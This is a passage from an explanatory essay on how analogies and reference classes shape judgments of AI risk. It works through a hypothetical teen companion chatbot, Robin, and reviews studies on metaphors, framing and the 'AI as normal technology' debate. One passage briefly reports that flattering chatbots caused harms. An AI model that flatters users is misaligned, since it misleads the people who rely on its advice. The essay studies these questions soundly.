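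In an earlier experiment with this design, people gave the better answer only 30% of the time. Of 47 participants, 22 consistently based their predictions on the likelier child alone, and only seven consistently used both children. They put the chance that Federico drew the square at around 65%, so they knew Cyrus might have drawn it, but they ignored the remaining 35% when they predicted the pattern. Ross and Murphy's *Category-based predictions* found the same habit with stories in which an object might be either of two things, even when they stressed the uncertainty.

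Murphy and colleagues randomly divided 48 people into two groups. One group named the most likely child and gave a probability, as before, while the other wrote down a probability for every child. The first group used both categories in 34% of its predictions and the second in 69%. After five experiments, the researchers concluded that people do better by having both categories in mind when they predict, rather than by understanding the principle.

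A parent who thinks Robin is probably like a video game but possibly like a medicine may therefore set a time limit and not think further about dependence. (The next section calculates how much harm this habit can do.) In the experiment, only one child drew the new square, so ignoring Cyrus does no harm if Federico drew it. But Robin can resemble a game in how it makes money and a medicine in how it relieves distress, so a parent who considers only the likelier comparison will always leave something out.

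### Hazards with similar names

People often judge an unfamiliar danger by comparing it with a familiar one. Visschers, Meertens and colleagues (2007), in *How does the general public evaluate risk information?*, first studied this through interviews and group discussions in the Dutch town of Maastricht. Participants read newspaper-style articles about little-known risks, such as chemicals in cosmetics and traces of medicines in the environment. They often compared these risks with ones they already knew, usually before the interviewer asked them to.

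Two women read the same article about acrylamide, a chemical in some foods that may cause cancer in large amounts, and judged the risk differently. One thought of French fries, which she already considered unhealthy because of the fat, so she concluded that acrylamide was dangerous too and overlooked its presence in healthy foods such as bread. The other thought of fruit sprayed with insecticide. She concluded that nobody could avoid acrylamide and that she would accept the risk.

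Other participants used comparisons to suggest how a problem might turn out. One person compared phthalates, which are chemicals in cosmetics, to thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects. Another compared them to the gases in old refrigerators, which manufacturers managed to replace. The first comparison is a reason to test a product before selling it, while the second is a reason to expect that someone will fix the product later.

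Visschers and colleagues then surveyed a Dutch internet panel in 2004 to find out how people choose these comparisons. The analysis covered 256 people, who rated three risks that were unfamiliar at the time: food irradiation, bird flu and the transport of chlorine by train. For each one, they named another risk that it brought to mind, and they rated that risk a week later. The more dangerous people rated one risk in a pair, the more dangerous they tended to rate the other, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.48 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).

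This could just mean that nervous people rate everything as dangerous. To check, the researchers had the same people rate risks that nobody had connected with the new ones. For bird flu and chlorine, these ratings were less closely related to the rating of the new risk, so nervousness can't be the whole explanation. For food irradiation, the researchers found no significant difference.

People seem to have chosen comparisons mostly by the words in a risk's name. Food irradiation reminded them either of food risks, such as genetically modified crops and food poisoning, or of radiation risks, such as radioactivity and mobile phones. The researchers also compared the risks on ten characteristics, including how well people could control them and what benefits they brought, for a total of 30 comparisons across the three new risks. If people had chosen by similarity in these characteristics, the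 risk they named should usually have been closer to the new risk than an unrelated one was. It was closer on only 8 of the 30 comparisons and further away on 10.

A survey like this can't show that thinking of the familiar risk changed anyone's view of the new one, which Visschers and colleagues say still needs testing. But it gives a reason to be careful about names. "Companion chatbot" is likely to remind people of pets, friends and other chatbots. The phrase doesn't suggest a sleeping pill, which is the comparison that raises the question of dependence.

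### What Americans compare AI to

*From tools to thieves* has the largest collection of the public's own comparisons for AI. Between May 2023 and August 2024, with some gaps, Cheng and colleagues asked about 1,000 Americans a month to complete a sentence beginning "AI is like" and give a reason. The researchers discarded 276 answers that seemed to be written by a chatbot and ended up with 11,790 usable metaphors. They used software to group answers with similar meanings, then merged and named the groups by hand. The table shows ten of the 20 resulting metaphors.

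| AI is like… | Share of answers | Change over the period |
|---|---|---|
| a tool | 10% | No clear change |
| a brain | 10% | No clear change |
| a search engine | 9% | Fell |
| an assistant | 8% | Rose |
| a robot | 8% | Rose |
| a computer | 7% | Fell |
| a teacher | 3% | Rose |
| a friend | 2% | Rose |
| a god | 1% | Rose |
| a thief | 0.5% | No clear change |

No single comparison dominated, but Americans increasingly compared AI to people rather than machines. The share of metaphors that treated AI as human-like grew by 34%. The researchers also used software to score how closely each answer resembled words for warmth, such as kindness, and words for competence. Warmth rose by 41% while competence fell by 8%, so Americans were not simply becoming more impressed with AI. Different people answered each month, so the figures show a shift in the population but don't show how individual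 views changed.

People who compared AI to a friend, a teacher, an assistant, a library, a brain or a god tended to trust it more. Those who called it a thief, often because it uses other people's writing and art, trusted it less, though only 57 people gave answers of this kind.

These links were modest. Together, age, gender, ethnicity, survey month and how often people used AI explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 metaphors explained another 3%, and adding the scores for warmth, competence and human-likeness explained a further 6%. The survey also can't show which came first, since people may call AI a friend because they already trust it. Participants chose their metaphor before answering the trust questions, so having just written "thief" or "friend" may have affected their answers. Experiments that assign people a comparison, covered in a later section, give better evidence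 of cause.

The same metaphor could also express different views. Some people compared AI to a dog that learns tricks, and one compared it to a dog that might suddenly bite. Someone else called it a friend "you never had, but maybe never wanted". Counting metaphors therefore shows which comparisons people start with, but not always what they conclude about AI.

Medicines, video games and social media are not among the 20. This may be partly because the question was about the best metaphor for how AI *works*, which invites more comparisons with things that think, search or calculate than with things that harm people. The question was also about AI in general, and people might answer differently about an app like Robin. Still, anyone who wants the public to ask whether a chatbot needs testing before sale, as a medicine does, will probably have to suggest the comparison themselves.

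### Comparisons that suit the speaker

Many people with a stake in the outcome suggest comparisons, and they seldom choose one that hurts their case. Moreau and colleagues told firms that they could choose the category that makes buyers expect more of a new product. If people tend to keep the first label they hear, suggesting one early also helps, and a product's maker usually gets to speak first.

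Moreau and colleagues also warned that buyers will be dissatisfied if their expectations are set too high. The risk of dissatisfying buyers offers some protection against misleading analogies when faults are easy to see. Someone who expects sharp pictures from a digital camera will notice blurred ones on the first day. But if Robin gradually makes a teenager lonelier, her parents may blame her age or a change of school, and the company may never face any consequences for having called Robin a friend.

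The Segway, a two-wheeled electric vehicle that the rider steers by leaning, shows how a company can describe one product in very different ways. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, its inventor, Dean Kamen, said in 2001 that it would do for city dwellers what Henry Ford had done for rural America. The company's website more modestly called it a "small electric vehicle". The comparison with Ford suggests that a whole country will soon travel differently. The website's term groups the Segway with mobility scooters and electric bicycles, and raises more ordinary questions, such as whether people may ride it on the pavement. A critic could have accepted the comparison with Ford and pointed out that mass motoring also brought road deaths.

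Politicians choose comparisons from history in the same way. According to E-International Relations' *History, Learning, and International Relations*, they sometimes decide on a policy for other reasons and then look for a lesson from the past to sell it. Some also rewrite the past to fit the policy. For example, American supporters of military intervention promoted a history of the Vietnam War in which the United States could have won. Spellman and Holyoak changed how students matched two wars by stressing different true facts about one of them, so a speaker willing to distort the facts has even more ways to steer the comparison.

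Opponents in a dispute over AI can choose analogies that lead to opposite conclusions. In the lawsuits over image generators, calling the software a "collage tool" suggests that it cuts up and reuses artists' pictures, while calling it an "art inspector" suggests that it copies nothing.

Robin's maker would have reason to change its comparison to suit the audience. It could advertise Robin to teenagers as a friend who remembers everything, but might describe it to a New York regulator as a planning tool, which could fall outside the state's definition of an AI companion.

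A self-serving motive is a reason to check an analogy, but it doesn't make the analogy wrong. Bartha's two requirements concern the source and the target, not the speaker. Even if a rival company compares Robin to a habit-forming sedative because it wants Robin's customers, those customers might still find it hard to stop using Robin.

However, the rival's motive makes the choice of analogy less informative. If a doctor with no stake in the matter says that Robin reminds her of a sedative, her choice is some evidence that the comparison fits, because she could easily have chosen another. The rival would have made the same comparison whatever Robin was like. The rival's failure to mention any differences between Robin and a sedative is also poor evidence that there are none.

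A company can also use two comparisons without contradicting itself. Robin could remember a quarrel as a friend does and keep a revision timetable as a planner does. But if the company advertises that Robin notices when a user is upset, and states in its terms of service that Robin cannot assess anyone's state of mind, at least one of those statements is false. A parent can see that without deciding whether Robin is more like a friend or a planner.

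## How the choice of reference class changes the estimated risk

A regulator who thinks of Robin as a video game will look up how often games seriously harm people, while one who thinks of it as a sedative will look up the rate for sedatives, which is much higher. Each has chosen a reference class, perhaps without noticing. If they rely only on the most likely comparison, as many people did in Murphy and colleagues' experiments, they can miss a risk large enough to change the decision.

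### Every case belongs to many classes

The Victorian logician John Venn illustrated the difficulty with the example of John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis. Records of Englishmen aged fifty give one estimate of his chance of living to sixty-one, and records of people with tuberculosis give another. Smith belongs to both groups, and his other properties place him in countless more.

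The philosopher Hans Reichenbach named this the problem of the reference class. In *The Theory of Probability* (1949), he advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For Smith, that would be fifty-year-old Englishmen with consumption, if there were enough recorded cases. A narrower class leaves out people who differ from Smith in ways that may affect survival, but it also contains fewer cases, which makes the rate less reliable.

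The insurer wants to know how likely Robin's maker is to withdraw it within five years. The class of all consumer apps contains many products, but most are nothing like Robin. The class of chatbots that are built for 16-year-olds, remember users and write to them first might contain only three. Suppose all three lasted five years. That is consistent with a withdrawal rate of zero, but also with a rate of one in two, at which all three would survive one time in eight. The most relevant class is therefore too small to narrow the insurer's estimate much.

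Reichenbach's advice also doesn't help when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. Robin is both an app for teenagers and a product that people use to relieve distress, and each class includes many things that the other doesn't. Reichenbach thought the only option then was to gather statistics on the overlap, but nobody has those statistics for a new product.

The philosopher James Franklin has proposed defining the class only by features that affect the outcome. To predict the price of a house, for example, one would use the number of bathrooms but not the owner's eye colour. His proposal is close to Bartha's demand for a link between the shared features and the conclusion, and it rules out many silly classes. But applying it requires knowing which features matter, and in Robin's case nobody yet knows whether the unprompted messages do.

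It may seem that only people who define probability as a frequency need to worry about any of this. Alan Hájek argues otherwise in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), which goes through the main accounts of probability in turn:

- The **classical** account counts equally possible cases, so someone must decide how to divide up the possibilities.
- The **logical** account measures how strongly evidence supports a conclusion, so the answer depends on which evidence goes in.
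- The **propensity** account concerns the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome, which varies with how people describe the set-up.
- The **subjective** account treats probability as a person's degree of belief. In its most permissive form it avoids the problem, but only by giving no advice on what to believe. Once it tells people to match their beliefs to known frequencies, it has to say which frequencies.

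Hájek concludes that conditional probabilities are the basic kind. On this view, a regulator should ask for the chance that Robin harms a user given that Robin is, say, a social app or a companion for teenagers, rather than for a single unconditional chance. That makes each number clearer, but the regulator still has to make one decision from several numbers.

### The outside view

Base rates are worth finding because people often forecast badly without them. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that planners tend to underestimate costs, delays and risks because they take the *inside view*, concentrating on the details of their own project. Taking the *outside view* means looking at how similar projects turned out.

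Bent Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI turned the idea into a procedure for the UK Department for Transport in 2004. In *reference class forecasting*, planners choose a class of similar past projects, work out the distribution of their results, and use it to predict the result of a new project.

Edinburgh's Tram Line 2 was one of the first projects assessed this way. Its planners expected it to cost £320 million, including £64 million for unforeseen costs. In October 2004 the engineering firm Ove Arup and Partners Scotland used the new guidelines to calculate that £357 million would give an even chance of staying within budget, and £400 million an 80% chance. The line opened in 2014, three years late, at a cost of about £628 million in 2004 prices. A budget of £400 million would have covered only about a quarter of the overrun. The outside view improved the forecast, but the reference class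 didn't quite fit. Arup had warned that its figures were probably too low because the guidelines were meant for projects closer to construction.

Reference class forecasting suits transport projects fairly well because governments have finished many of them, and anyone can compare the final bill with the budget. Companion chatbots have few predecessors and a short record. Their makers may not count harms in the same way, or at all, and an update can change the product overnight. When there are too few cases for statistics, forecasters can use structured analogies, a way of comparing a handful of past cases systematically.

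The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, describe a spectrum of how useful reference classes are for prediction. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one. Estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the data used, which is good enough for an insurer. Political events are harder to classify. In 2015, a Greek exit from the euro could have counted as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor put human extinction caused by AI at the far end of the spectrum, as they see no useful reference class for it.

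Robin is much closer to the drivers. Serious harm to individual users can happen many times, so a record will eventually build up. It is hard to decide what to do before that happens.

### Four classes and one decision

Suppose a regulator acts against any product expected to cause more than 10 serious harms per 100,000 users a year. The regulator thinks Robin's rate will be close to that of one of four familiar products, and weights each product by how likely it is to be the match. All figures here are invented.

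| If Robin is like… | Serious harms per 100,000 users a year | Weight | Rate × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| office software | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| a video game | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| social media | 20 | 0.2 | 4 |
| a sedative | 200 | 0.1 | 20 |
| **Weighted average** | | | **24.34** |

A regulator who uses only the most likely class, office software, will expect 0.1 harms and do nothing. One who uses all four classes will expect about 24.3 harms, more than 240 times as many, and will act. Both hold the same beliefs about Robin, but the first has ignored a 30% chance that Robin's rate is above the limit.

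More than four-fifths of the average comes from the sedative, which has the smallest weight. If the regulator cut that weight from 10% to 2% and added the difference to office software's weight, the average would fall below 10. Deciding whether Robin is more like office software or a video game would make almost no difference. Few people could say with confidence whether an app has a 2% or a 10% chance of being as harmful as a sedative. The average is better than an estimate from a single class, but it is only as reliable as its weights.

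The estimate also depends on the kind of average used. The figure of 24.3 is an arithmetic mean. A weighted geometric mean of the same four rates, which is less affected by extreme values, is about 1.2. The arithmetic mean is the right one for expected harm, because if ten new apps with 100,000 users each matched the classes in these proportions, they would cause about 243 harms in a year, or 24.3 per app.

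Estimates based on real figures can vary just as much. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) collected base rates that might bear on the risk of catastrophe from superhuman AI. One group covered serious defects in consumer products, including car recalls and drugs withdrawn from sale. The rates in this group had an arithmetic mean of 2.29% but a geometric mean of 0.06%.

### What a year of data does

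Suppose Robin goes on sale anyway. In the first year, 100,000 teenagers use it and two suffer serious harm. If such harms happen independently at a steady rate, the Poisson formula gives the chance of exactly two as λ²e^(−λ)/2, where λ is the expected number. The regulator multiplies each old weight by the corresponding chance, then divides each result by their total so the new weights add up to 1.

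| If Robin is like… | Harms expected | Chance of exactly two | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| office software | 0.1 | 0.0045 | 0.4 | 0.03 |
| a video game | 1 | 0.18 | 0.3 | 0.97 |
| social media | 20 | 0.0000004 | 0.2 | about 0 |
| a sedative | 200 | about 0 | 0.1 | about 0 |

The new estimate is about 0.97 harms per 100,000 users a year, so the regulator no longer has a reason to act. The starting weights now make little difference. Even a regulator who had started with 90% of the weight on the sedative and split the rest equally among the other three would end with nearly all of it on the video game.

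The estimate is about half the observed rate because the calculation allows Robin only four possible rates, and the video game's fits best. A better model would let Robin have its own rate. The decision would probably be the same, though, because if the true rate were 10, the chance of seeing two or fewer harms would be only about 0.3%.

The estimate depends more on the analogy when the trial is smaller. If 100 teenagers used Robin for a year without serious harm, the estimate would fall only from 24.3 to about 21, which is still above the limit. With 1,000 teenagers and no serious harm, it would fall to about 7. A company that cites a few dozen happy testers therefore gives little reassurance to someone who fears that Robin is like a sedative.

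Collecting the data also exposes people to the risk. If Robin had been as harmful as the sedative, about 200 teenagers would have suffered serious harm in that first year, compared with about two in a trial of 1,000. This is a good reason to release such a product in stages, even if the regulator expects the data to be reassuring.

### What counts as a harm

The calculation took the two harms as given, but the choice of analogy also affects which harms people count. Suppose the maker kept records as an office software company might, listing only leaked data and dangerously wrong answers. Suppose also that another 30 teenagers stopped going to school because they couldn't leave Robin alone. Someone who had compared Robin to the sedative would have looked for dependence and counted these teenagers.

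With 32 harms instead of two, the same calculation puts nearly all the weight on social media. The estimate rises to about 20 and the regulator acts, even though what happened to the teenagers is the same. The base rates should also cover the same kinds of harm as the count for Robin. If the video game figure leaves out players who can't stop, but Robin's count includes such users, the comparison makes Robin look worse than it should.

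People also have to decide which harms Robin caused. Among 100,000 teenagers, some will become depressed in any year. A doctor who thinks of Robin as a medicine may report a new case as a suspected side effect, while one who thinks of it as office software may never ask whether the patient uses it. The presumption about self-harm in Senator Gonzalez's New York bill would settle part of this question by law. For other harms, comparing Robin's users with similar teenagers who don't use it would again provide the best evidence.

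Data can correct a bad starting analogy only for the harms that someone thought to record. A regulator who wants a fair test should list the harms to record before the launch, drawing on several analogies, including ones that seem unlikely.

### Does AI belong with ordinary technologies?

People also disagree about the reference class for AI as a whole. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, and reject the view that it is akin to a separate species. They mean "normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat AI.

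Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will transform society over decades, because people need time to turn new methods into products and more time to change how they work. AI's benefits and harms arise when people deploy it, so gradual adoption leaves many chances to intervene. They therefore want governments to build resilience, and warn that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

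A "normal" technology can still be dangerous and hard to predict. In the journalist Derek Thompson's summary of Narayanan and Kapoor's case, normal technologies have brought financial bubbles, monopolies, lost jobs and periods of chaos before safety rules caught up, as in American coal mining. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) note that the spread of AI companions and some of the harms of flattering chatbots surprised most observers, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections did not happen.

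This position is in some tension with their earlier essay, because it seems odd to class AI with electricity if AI is too unlike anything before it to have a reference class for extinction. They would presumably reply that the history of electricity shows how technologies spread but doesn't give a probability of disaster. That is consistent, and they were right that the available probabilities are unreliable. In a forecasting tournament they discuss, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median specialist forecaster put it at 0.38%. Freitas Groff found that different ways of combining reference classes gave estimates from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 by 2070. However, a minister who hears that AI is normal will probably conclude that catastrophe is unlikely, even though the class of normal technologies doesn't give a probability of catastrophe either.

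The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change, makes a similar objection in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that being very uncertain about a danger is no reason to act as if there were none. Its example is the debate over COVID-19 in early March 2020. "Growthers" extrapolated from the virus's spread in Wuhan and correctly expected a pandemic, while "base-raters" thought the worst outcomes unlikely because the world seldom changes that fast. This is one case, chosen with hindsight, and it has to be weighed against the argument that most past fears about technology proved false. But the growthers had direct evidence of how the virus was spreading, and such evidence should count for more than a base rate, as it did for Robin.

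Other critics dispute whether AI belongs in the same class as earlier inventions. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) argues that those inventions gave people better tools for acting on their thoughts, while AI imitates thinking itself. The essay also objects to dismissing predictions of a sudden break with the past because many earlier ones were wrong. If that were reason enough, nobody could ever expect a change larger than those already seen. This is a good objection to treating past changes as an upper limit, but it doesn't show that AI will exceed them.

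The historian Adam Tooze (2026), in *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, suspects that people choose historical analogies for comfort, since the usual ones end with the danger defeated or managed. Like any other motive for choosing an analogy, comfort is a reason to check the electricity comparison, but it doesn't show that the comparison is wrong.

In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published in the magazine Asterisk, members of both camps agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning systems that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans. They also agree that if companies built and deployed such systems within a decade, the result would not be normal. They mainly disagree about whether AI that improves AI research could make this happen so soon. In *What will be left for us to work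 on?*, Narayanan (2026) still defends the normal-technology framework "unless and until" something breaks with the past, such as this kind of self-improvement.

There is now some evidence on that condition. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models had recently made about as much progress in one year as they would have made in two at the earlier pace. It attributed most of the acceleration to help from AI. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) cites this work and now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) points out that Anthropic commissioned METR's report and redacted the most useful evidence.

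METR's estimate is a reason to give less weight to the reference class of electricity and the internet, because it concerns the condition Narayanan named. But it measures progress inside a laboratory, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the main limits to lie outside the laboratory. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Lee Vinsel (2026) thinks people are taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable". Vinsel and METR could both be right, since research can speed up while the public adopts its results at an ordinary pace.

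None of this gives the regulator an estimate of Robin's risk. Electricity powers both reading lamps and electric fences, and nobody would estimate the danger of either from the safety record of electricity as a whole. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI in general is a normal technology, Robin could still be one of its more harmful products. To find out, the regulator would have to count harms to Robin's users.

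## Experiments on describing AI as a machine, a tool or a companion

A regulator can calculate how far the estimate for Robin moves when a sedative replaces office software as the comparison. Most people never do such a calculation. They hear a comparison in a news report or an advertisement and may not notice it, so researchers have to measure how much it affects them. Researchers usually give randomly chosen groups different descriptions of the same thing and then ask every group the same questions. A change in judgment caused by how something is presented is called a *framing effect*. Unlike Cheng and colleagues' survey of American metaphors for AI, such an experiment can show that the description caused a difference in people's answers.

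### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known test of this kind is about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) first asked 28 people how to deal with a real virus infecting a city or a real wild beast preying on one. Everyone asked about the virus wanted to find its source and stop it spreading, and everyone asked about the beast wanted to catch it and then kill or cage it. If people reason the same way about crime, they should favour social reform when it is described as a virus, and police and prisons when it is described as a beast.

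In the first experiment, 485 students read a short report on rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Everyone saw the same statistics, but one version described crime as a beast "preying on" the city and the other as a virus "infecting" it. The students then wrote what Addison should do. Four further experiments, with online participants, changed how the metaphor appeared. The table shows how many people favoured enforcement over reform in each experiment.

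| What differed between the groups | Beast | Virus |
|---|---|---|
| Several phrases throughout the report | 74% | 56% |
| One word in the opening sentence | 71% | 54% |
| A synonym task for "beast" or "virus" before a report with neither word | 64% | 65% |
| One word in the opening sentence; readers chose what to investigate | 40% | 22% |
| One word in the closing sentence; readers chose what to investigate | 31% | 36% |

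The synonym task made no difference, so people have to apply the word "beast" to crime, not just have it in mind, for it to have an effect. The metaphor also had no clear effect when it came at the end of the report, which suggests that it works by changing how people read what follows. Moreau and colleagues similarly found that the first advertisement for a digital camera influenced people more than the second.

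Few readers thought the metaphor had affected them. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked the 485 students to underline the most influential part of the report, only 15 chose the metaphor, and most chose the statistics.

In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) doubted that one word could have such a large effect. The crime report contained other phrases that suit a beast or a virus, such as "defense systems have weakened". It also had no neutral version, and nobody had asked readers for their views beforehand. Steen and colleagues ran one experiment in the Netherlands and three in the United States, adding a version that called crime a "problem" and versions without the supporting phrases. Readers ranked five policies, and each reader's score was the number of enforcement policies in their top two.

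The metaphor had no detectable effect in any of the four experiments. In the largest, with 1,026 people, the average score was 1.05 for the beast, 1.09 for the virus and 1.10 for the problem.

In the two experiments that measured views beforehand, people favoured enforcement more after reading the report, whichever version they read. The average rose from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Netherlands and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the United States. Steen and colleagues attributed the rise to the mere act of reading about crime. But the question had also changed, because people first ranked policies for their country's top ten cities and then for a single city where crime was rising fast. Some may have thought that such a city needed more police.

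*Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015), a reply to Steen and colleagues, attributed the conflicting results to one of the five policies, which combined neighbourhood watch programmes with community outreach. People had rated it 59 in 2011 on a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), so both teams had counted it as enforcement. A new group rated it 37 in 2014. The reply reclassified the policy as reform and combined data from Steen and colleagues' largest experiment with data from a new one. In the combined data, 34.0% of beast readers and 29.6% of virus readers chose enforcement. Under the old classification, virus readers in the same data had appeared more likely than beast readers to choose enforcement.

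The effect is fragile because it changed direction when researchers reclassified one policy, even though separate ratings supported the reclassification. A better test in the same paper left out the disputed policy and asked 521 people to choose between more street patrols and educational reform. Patrols were chosen by 61.0% of those who read the beast metaphor and 53.4% of those who read the virus metaphor. If the metaphor had no effect, about 4% of such experiments would show a gap at least this large.

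The metaphor may change the answer of about 8 readers in 100, less than half the gap in the first experiment. Political party made a bigger difference in the two-option test, where 70.7% of Republicans and 48.8% of Democrats chose patrols, a gap almost three times as large as the metaphor's. In the 2011 paper, however, Thibodeau and Boroditsky wrote that the metaphor mattered more than party.

Research on other metaphors has found similar results. *Evaluating the Influence of Metaphor in News on Foreign-Policy Support* (Ahrens, Burgers and Zhong, 2022) cites three meta-analyses, which combine the results of many earlier studies. In these analyses, metaphors made a text more persuasive on average than literal wording did, but the effects were small and varied a good deal.

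Some of this persuasion may have little to do with analogy and may just reflect a preference for the writing. In one of Ahrens and colleagues' experiments, people read an invented opinion article in favour of sending United Nations troops into a conflict. Depending on the version, it warned that a region would be "trapped", "entangled" or "involved" in war. Readers of the version with fresher metaphors, such as "entangled", rated the text as clearer and more believable than readers of the literal version did, and higher ratings went with more support for the policy.

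### Three videos about language models

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, tested much longer messages. The subject was large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In November 2024 the researchers recruited 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI and randomly assigned each of them to one of three videos or to no video. The videos lasted under five minutes and had the same narrator, introduction, conclusion and explanation of how the models learn from data. They differed in one section:

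- The **machine** video explained the mechanism that produces the text.
- The **tool** video explained which tasks the models are good for.
- The **companion** video described the models as possible social partners with intentions of their own.

The design follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that people can explain a complex thing by its mechanism, by its purpose, or by treating it as something with beliefs and intentions.

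Participants then used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions and feeling tired. A statistical analysis grouped the capacities that people tended to rate alike.

| Average rating | Companion video | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive, such as remembering things | 5.00 | 4.47 |
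| Emotional, such as having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The overall difference of 0.36 is 6% of the scale's range. Even after the companion video, people on average gave the emotional capacities a low rating. The effect remained when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities that the video had mentioned, so viewers had drawn conclusions of their own, as Gentner's account of analogy predicts.

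But they did not trust what the models produce more. Average trust was 4.77 after the tool video and 4.31 after the companion video, with the other two groups in between. The tool and machine videos also made people more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted. This may be because people expect a tool to work, whereas a companion can be good company even if it gets facts wrong.

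The result also bears on Cheng and colleagues' survey, in which people who called AI a friend tended to trust it more. If the comparison itself caused that trust, the companion video should have raised trust too. But hearing the comparison from someone else may affect people differently from thinking of it themselves, and the two studies may have measured different kinds of trust.

In August 2025 Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and found the same effect on beliefs about mental capacities. They also tested whether the videos changed what people do. For each of eight factual questions, participants read a response from an invented AI system called Theta and then chose between two possible answers. Half of Theta's responses were correct, and half contradicted themselves. For example, when asked whether it is possible to scuba dive at the sunken city of Port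 Royal, Theta first said that it was possible and then that it was completely banned. The researchers counted how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

The choice of video made almost no difference to overall agreement with Theta, which ranged from 74% to 77% across the groups. But the machine video made contradictions reduce agreement more. Among people who had watched it, agreement fell from 87% for consistent responses to 57% for contradictory ones, compared with a fall from 85% to 62% across all participants.

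Thinking of the system as a machine may have made people a little more alert to visible faults. It did not protect them from wrong answers that were internally consistent, because they accepted consistent responses at least as readily as everyone else did. Robin's advice about a quarrel might be bad without contradicting itself, so a similar video might not help a teenager who relied on that advice.

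Some participants rated the mental capacities only after working with Theta. Among those who had watched the companion video, the average rating for cognitive capacities was 5.41 after using Theta, compared with 5.83 for those who hadn't yet used it. Ratings were also lower after use among those who had watched the tool video, but the researchers found no clear drop across the three videos together, so this only hints that using a product can weaken the effect of its description. Theta contradicted itself half the time, which is a good reason to rate its mind lower. A teenager whose app remembers a recent quarrel might instead come to believe the description more.

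### The same articles with different verbs

Critics of *anthropomorphic language*, wording that gives a machine human traits, often object to single words such as "thinks" or "decides". Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such words matter when the content stays the same in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They took published articles about language models or about recommendation systems, which suggest what to buy or watch, and edited each into two versions. For example, one version stated that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the other replaced that phrase with "the mechanisms behind them".

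The analysis covered 815 Americans. Most read seven or eight pages about one of the technologies, in one of the two versions, but 97 instead read unedited articles about the dangers of AI. Everyone answered questions before and after reading. They ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by their responsibility for incidents such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. They also gave their views on losing control of AI, AI replacing human workers, how well safety testing works and whether AI is good for society.

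The researchers used Bayes factors to analyse the answers. Here, a Bayes factor is how many times more likely the observed answers are if the wording changed people's views than if it did not. Unlike a conventional significance test, it can therefore provide evidence that an effect is absent or negligible. A factor near 1 means that the answers fit both possibilities about equally well.

When Hou and colleagues combined the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other, whether AI will match human teachers. This is evidence against the idea that a few human-like verbs quickly change what the public thinks of AI.

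The evidence is less conclusive for language models alone, which are closer to Robin than film recommendation systems are. It favoured no effect on seven outcomes, weakly favoured an effect on one and was inconclusive on five. Those five included loss of human control and the AI system's own share of the responsibility, where words like "think" and "decide" seem most likely to matter. On the developer's responsibility, the evidence favoured no effect for both technologies. This offers some reassurance that human-like verbs don't let companies escape blame, although the experiment didn't test labels such as "assistant" and "ally".

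The articles about danger made readers see AI's effect on society as less positive (a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and reduced their confidence in safety testing (about 37). Results for the other outcomes were inconclusive or favoured no change. Loss of control was among the inconclusive ones, even though the articles described catastrophic risks.

The change in confidence about safety testing is less certain than its Bayes factor suggests. Everyone answered one set of questions on that topic before the reading and a different set afterwards. If the later questions tended to get gloomier answers, confidence would seem to fall whatever people had read. Comparing two groups who answered the same questions, as in the test of wording, largely removes this problem, but the danger articles had no such comparison group. The result on AI's effect on society doesn't have this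 weakness, because it came from a single general question.

Hou and colleagues asked readers to describe a conversation between a person and a chatbot, to check whether they had picked up the language. For language models, there was strong evidence that the two versions made no difference. After the danger articles, people used slightly more human-like wording. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but the Bayes factor was only 2.7, which is weak by the usual standards.

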